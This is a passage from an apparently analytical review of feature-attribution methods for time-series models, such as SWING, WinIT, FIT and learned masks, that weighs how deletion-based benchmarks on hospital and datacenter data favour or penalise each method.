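The most plausible cause is where the deletions take place. *DeltaSHAP* describes deleting up to a quarter of the new measurements at the latest step and nothing earlier. Kim and colleagues delete 50 values from anywhere in the model's windows. WinIT is especially good at finding old readings that still matter, but *DeltaSHAP*'s test doesn't delete old readings. At the latest step, WinIT's formula reduces to ordinary occlusion with a generated value. FIT scores results as they arrive and does much better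 when only the latest step counts, which fits this explanation.

WinIT's generator may also have worked less well in the first benchmark, where the standard error of WinIT's result was 1.48, compared with 0.04 in the second. But adding two standard errors would raise its score only to 13.0, still behind five other methods. A third difference is that the first benchmark measures movement in the current score, while the second measures movement in the score change. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

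How the methods compare also depends on how many values are deleted. Kim and colleagues also used Delayed Spike, a synthetic data set in which the label switches two steps after the spike. WinIT had the highest CPD of six methods when all 50 top-ranked values were deleted (427, against 318 for SWING), but the lowest when CPD was averaged over shorter lists (115, against 252 for SWING). WinIT probably included the spike among its 50 values but ranked it so far down that a doctor reading only the top three or four would miss it.

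In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, deleting the lowest-ranked values changed the output more than deleting the highest-ranked ones for every method except SWING. A random ranking should give equal total changes, so this result would suggest that most of these methods are worse than chance. But the result may instead be due to forward-filling, which replaces a deleted reading with the previous one. If a method ranks a constantly high heart rate at the top, deleting one reading this way changes nothing. SWING gives no weight to values that stay the same, so they fall to the bottom of its ranking. Deleting them there doesn't change the output, which improves SWING's result.

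Most of the cases in this benchmark are also changes in prediction too small to need explaining. Kim and colleagues separated changes of at least 10 percentage points from smaller ones. SWING's CPD was 397 for the large changes and 21 for the small ones, and its overall CPD of 24 implies that fewer than 1% of the changes were large. SWING led in both groups, but its advantage over integrated gradients was smaller for large changes (41%) than for small ones (86%).

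SWING's advantage also depends on the time between the two scores. It had the highest CPD for adjacent steps, but over 24 steps its CPD was 41.1, compared with 58.8 for TIMING and 45.8 for integrated gradients. Over 24 steps, SWING was still the best at identifying values that don't matter.

### Learned masks

Yadav and Subbian recommended learned masks in 2025 because the masks' weights changed smoothly over a patient's stay. In Kim and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, however, Dynamask ranked 12th of 15 by CPD and last by CPP, and ContraLSP ranked 11th by CPD. Enguehard's version, with learned replacements, ranked fourth by CPD and third by CPP, but on the sepsis data it fell to 11th on both measures.

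These results are compatible because a mask can be smooth without being faithful. Yadav and Subbian's recommendation still makes sense for someone who wants a readable overview of a whole stay, if a separate test shows that the highlighted inputs affect the prediction.

The low CPD scores may also underrate masks somewhat, because CPD depends on the order of the inputs' values. A mask selects a set of inputs that together preserve the prediction, and most of its values are close to 0 or 1, so the order among fifty values near 1 means little. When Jang and colleagues deleted 20% of the inputs together, the model's confidence in its prediction fell by 0.234 with Enguehard's mask and by 0.001 with integrated gradients.

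However, that comparison has the cancellation problem. Jang and colleagues observe that masks tend to give no importance to inputs that count against the prediction, so little cancels when the selected inputs are deleted together. A doctor who uses such a mask could miss the reassuring results. A fairer test would compare the effect of deleting a mask's whole set with the effect of deleting other sets of the same size and signs, but neither group did this.

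### A test of SWING on datacenter data

FIT, TIMING, DeltaSHAP and SWING each did well in tests that their own developers designed. Rajkumar and colleagues, who did not invent SWING, later tested it against other methods. They had built their datacenter monitor around SWING, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

They compared five methods on 50 moments from simulated temperature anomalies: SWING, KernelSHAP, LIME, and integrated gradients starting either from zeros or from the preceding window. The two windows behind each score change covered 21 time steps and eight sensors, 168 values in all. For each method, they set the top-ranked value to zero in both windows, then the top two, and so on up to eight, and measured how much the score change shrank on average. If a ranking is good, deleting its first few values should remove most of the change. The results did not support the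 claim that SWING is superior.

The test may have worked against SWING in two ways. It replaced deleted values with zeros, whereas SWING compares values with the recent past. It also measured the net reduction in the score change, so opposite effects could cancel. If a top-ranked value had been holding the change down, deleting it would make the change larger and lower the measured reduction, even though the value was important.

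The choice of moments also matters because all 50 came from labeled anomalies. In the middle of an anomaly, the score may hardly move between two readings ten seconds apart, leaving almost no change to explain, and deleting any input can easily make the difference larger. The moments also came from at most 12 separate anomalies, so they are not independent. Rajkumar and colleagues used their own implementation of SWING and did not check its numbers against the original code.

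These are reasons to doubt that SWING is worse than the alternatives, which the test did not show, but they do not support the claim that it is better in general. Its lead in the original benchmark came from hospital data, short intervals and forward-filling, and datacenter operators have little evidence that the lead would carry over to their data.

### How inputs act through one another

All these tests evaluate a list with one number per value, which can leave out how the values work together. Suppose two findings, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1. One model's score is $a \times b$ and another's is $(a+b)/2$. With zeros as the reference, each finding has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, and deleting the findings one after the other lowers each score by a total of 1. These identical results don't show that if treatment brings $a$ down to 0, the first score falls to 0 but the second only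 to 0.5.

One input can also change how another affects the score. For example, an oxygen saturation of 100% might lower the predicted risk for most patients but have no effect for patients on a ventilator. A ranking can put both the saturation and the ventilator setting near the top, but it cannot show that the saturation's effect depends on the ventilator setting. Longer chains, in which an early event changes the effect of a later one, which in turn changes the effect of a third, are even harder to recover from separate weights for each input.

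The State data contain a small example of an answer key that omits a feature the network may use. The hidden state is not an input, so the network has to infer from the values whether the second or the third feature currently determines the label. The third feature averages 0.5 in one state and −1.5 in the other, so a high value is evidence that the second feature determines the label. A network that uses this evidence relies on both features, but both versions of the answer key mark only the second as important.

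The best reply is that a ranking only needs to show a doctor with several hundred results which ones to look at first. She can work out many of the connections herself, so two related findings near the top of the list may be enough. Someone debugging the model needs the connections too, and can get some of them by scoring groups of inputs. FIT can score groups, but Tonekaboni and colleagues compared only single features to be fair to the other methods, so their benchmarks did not test group scoring.
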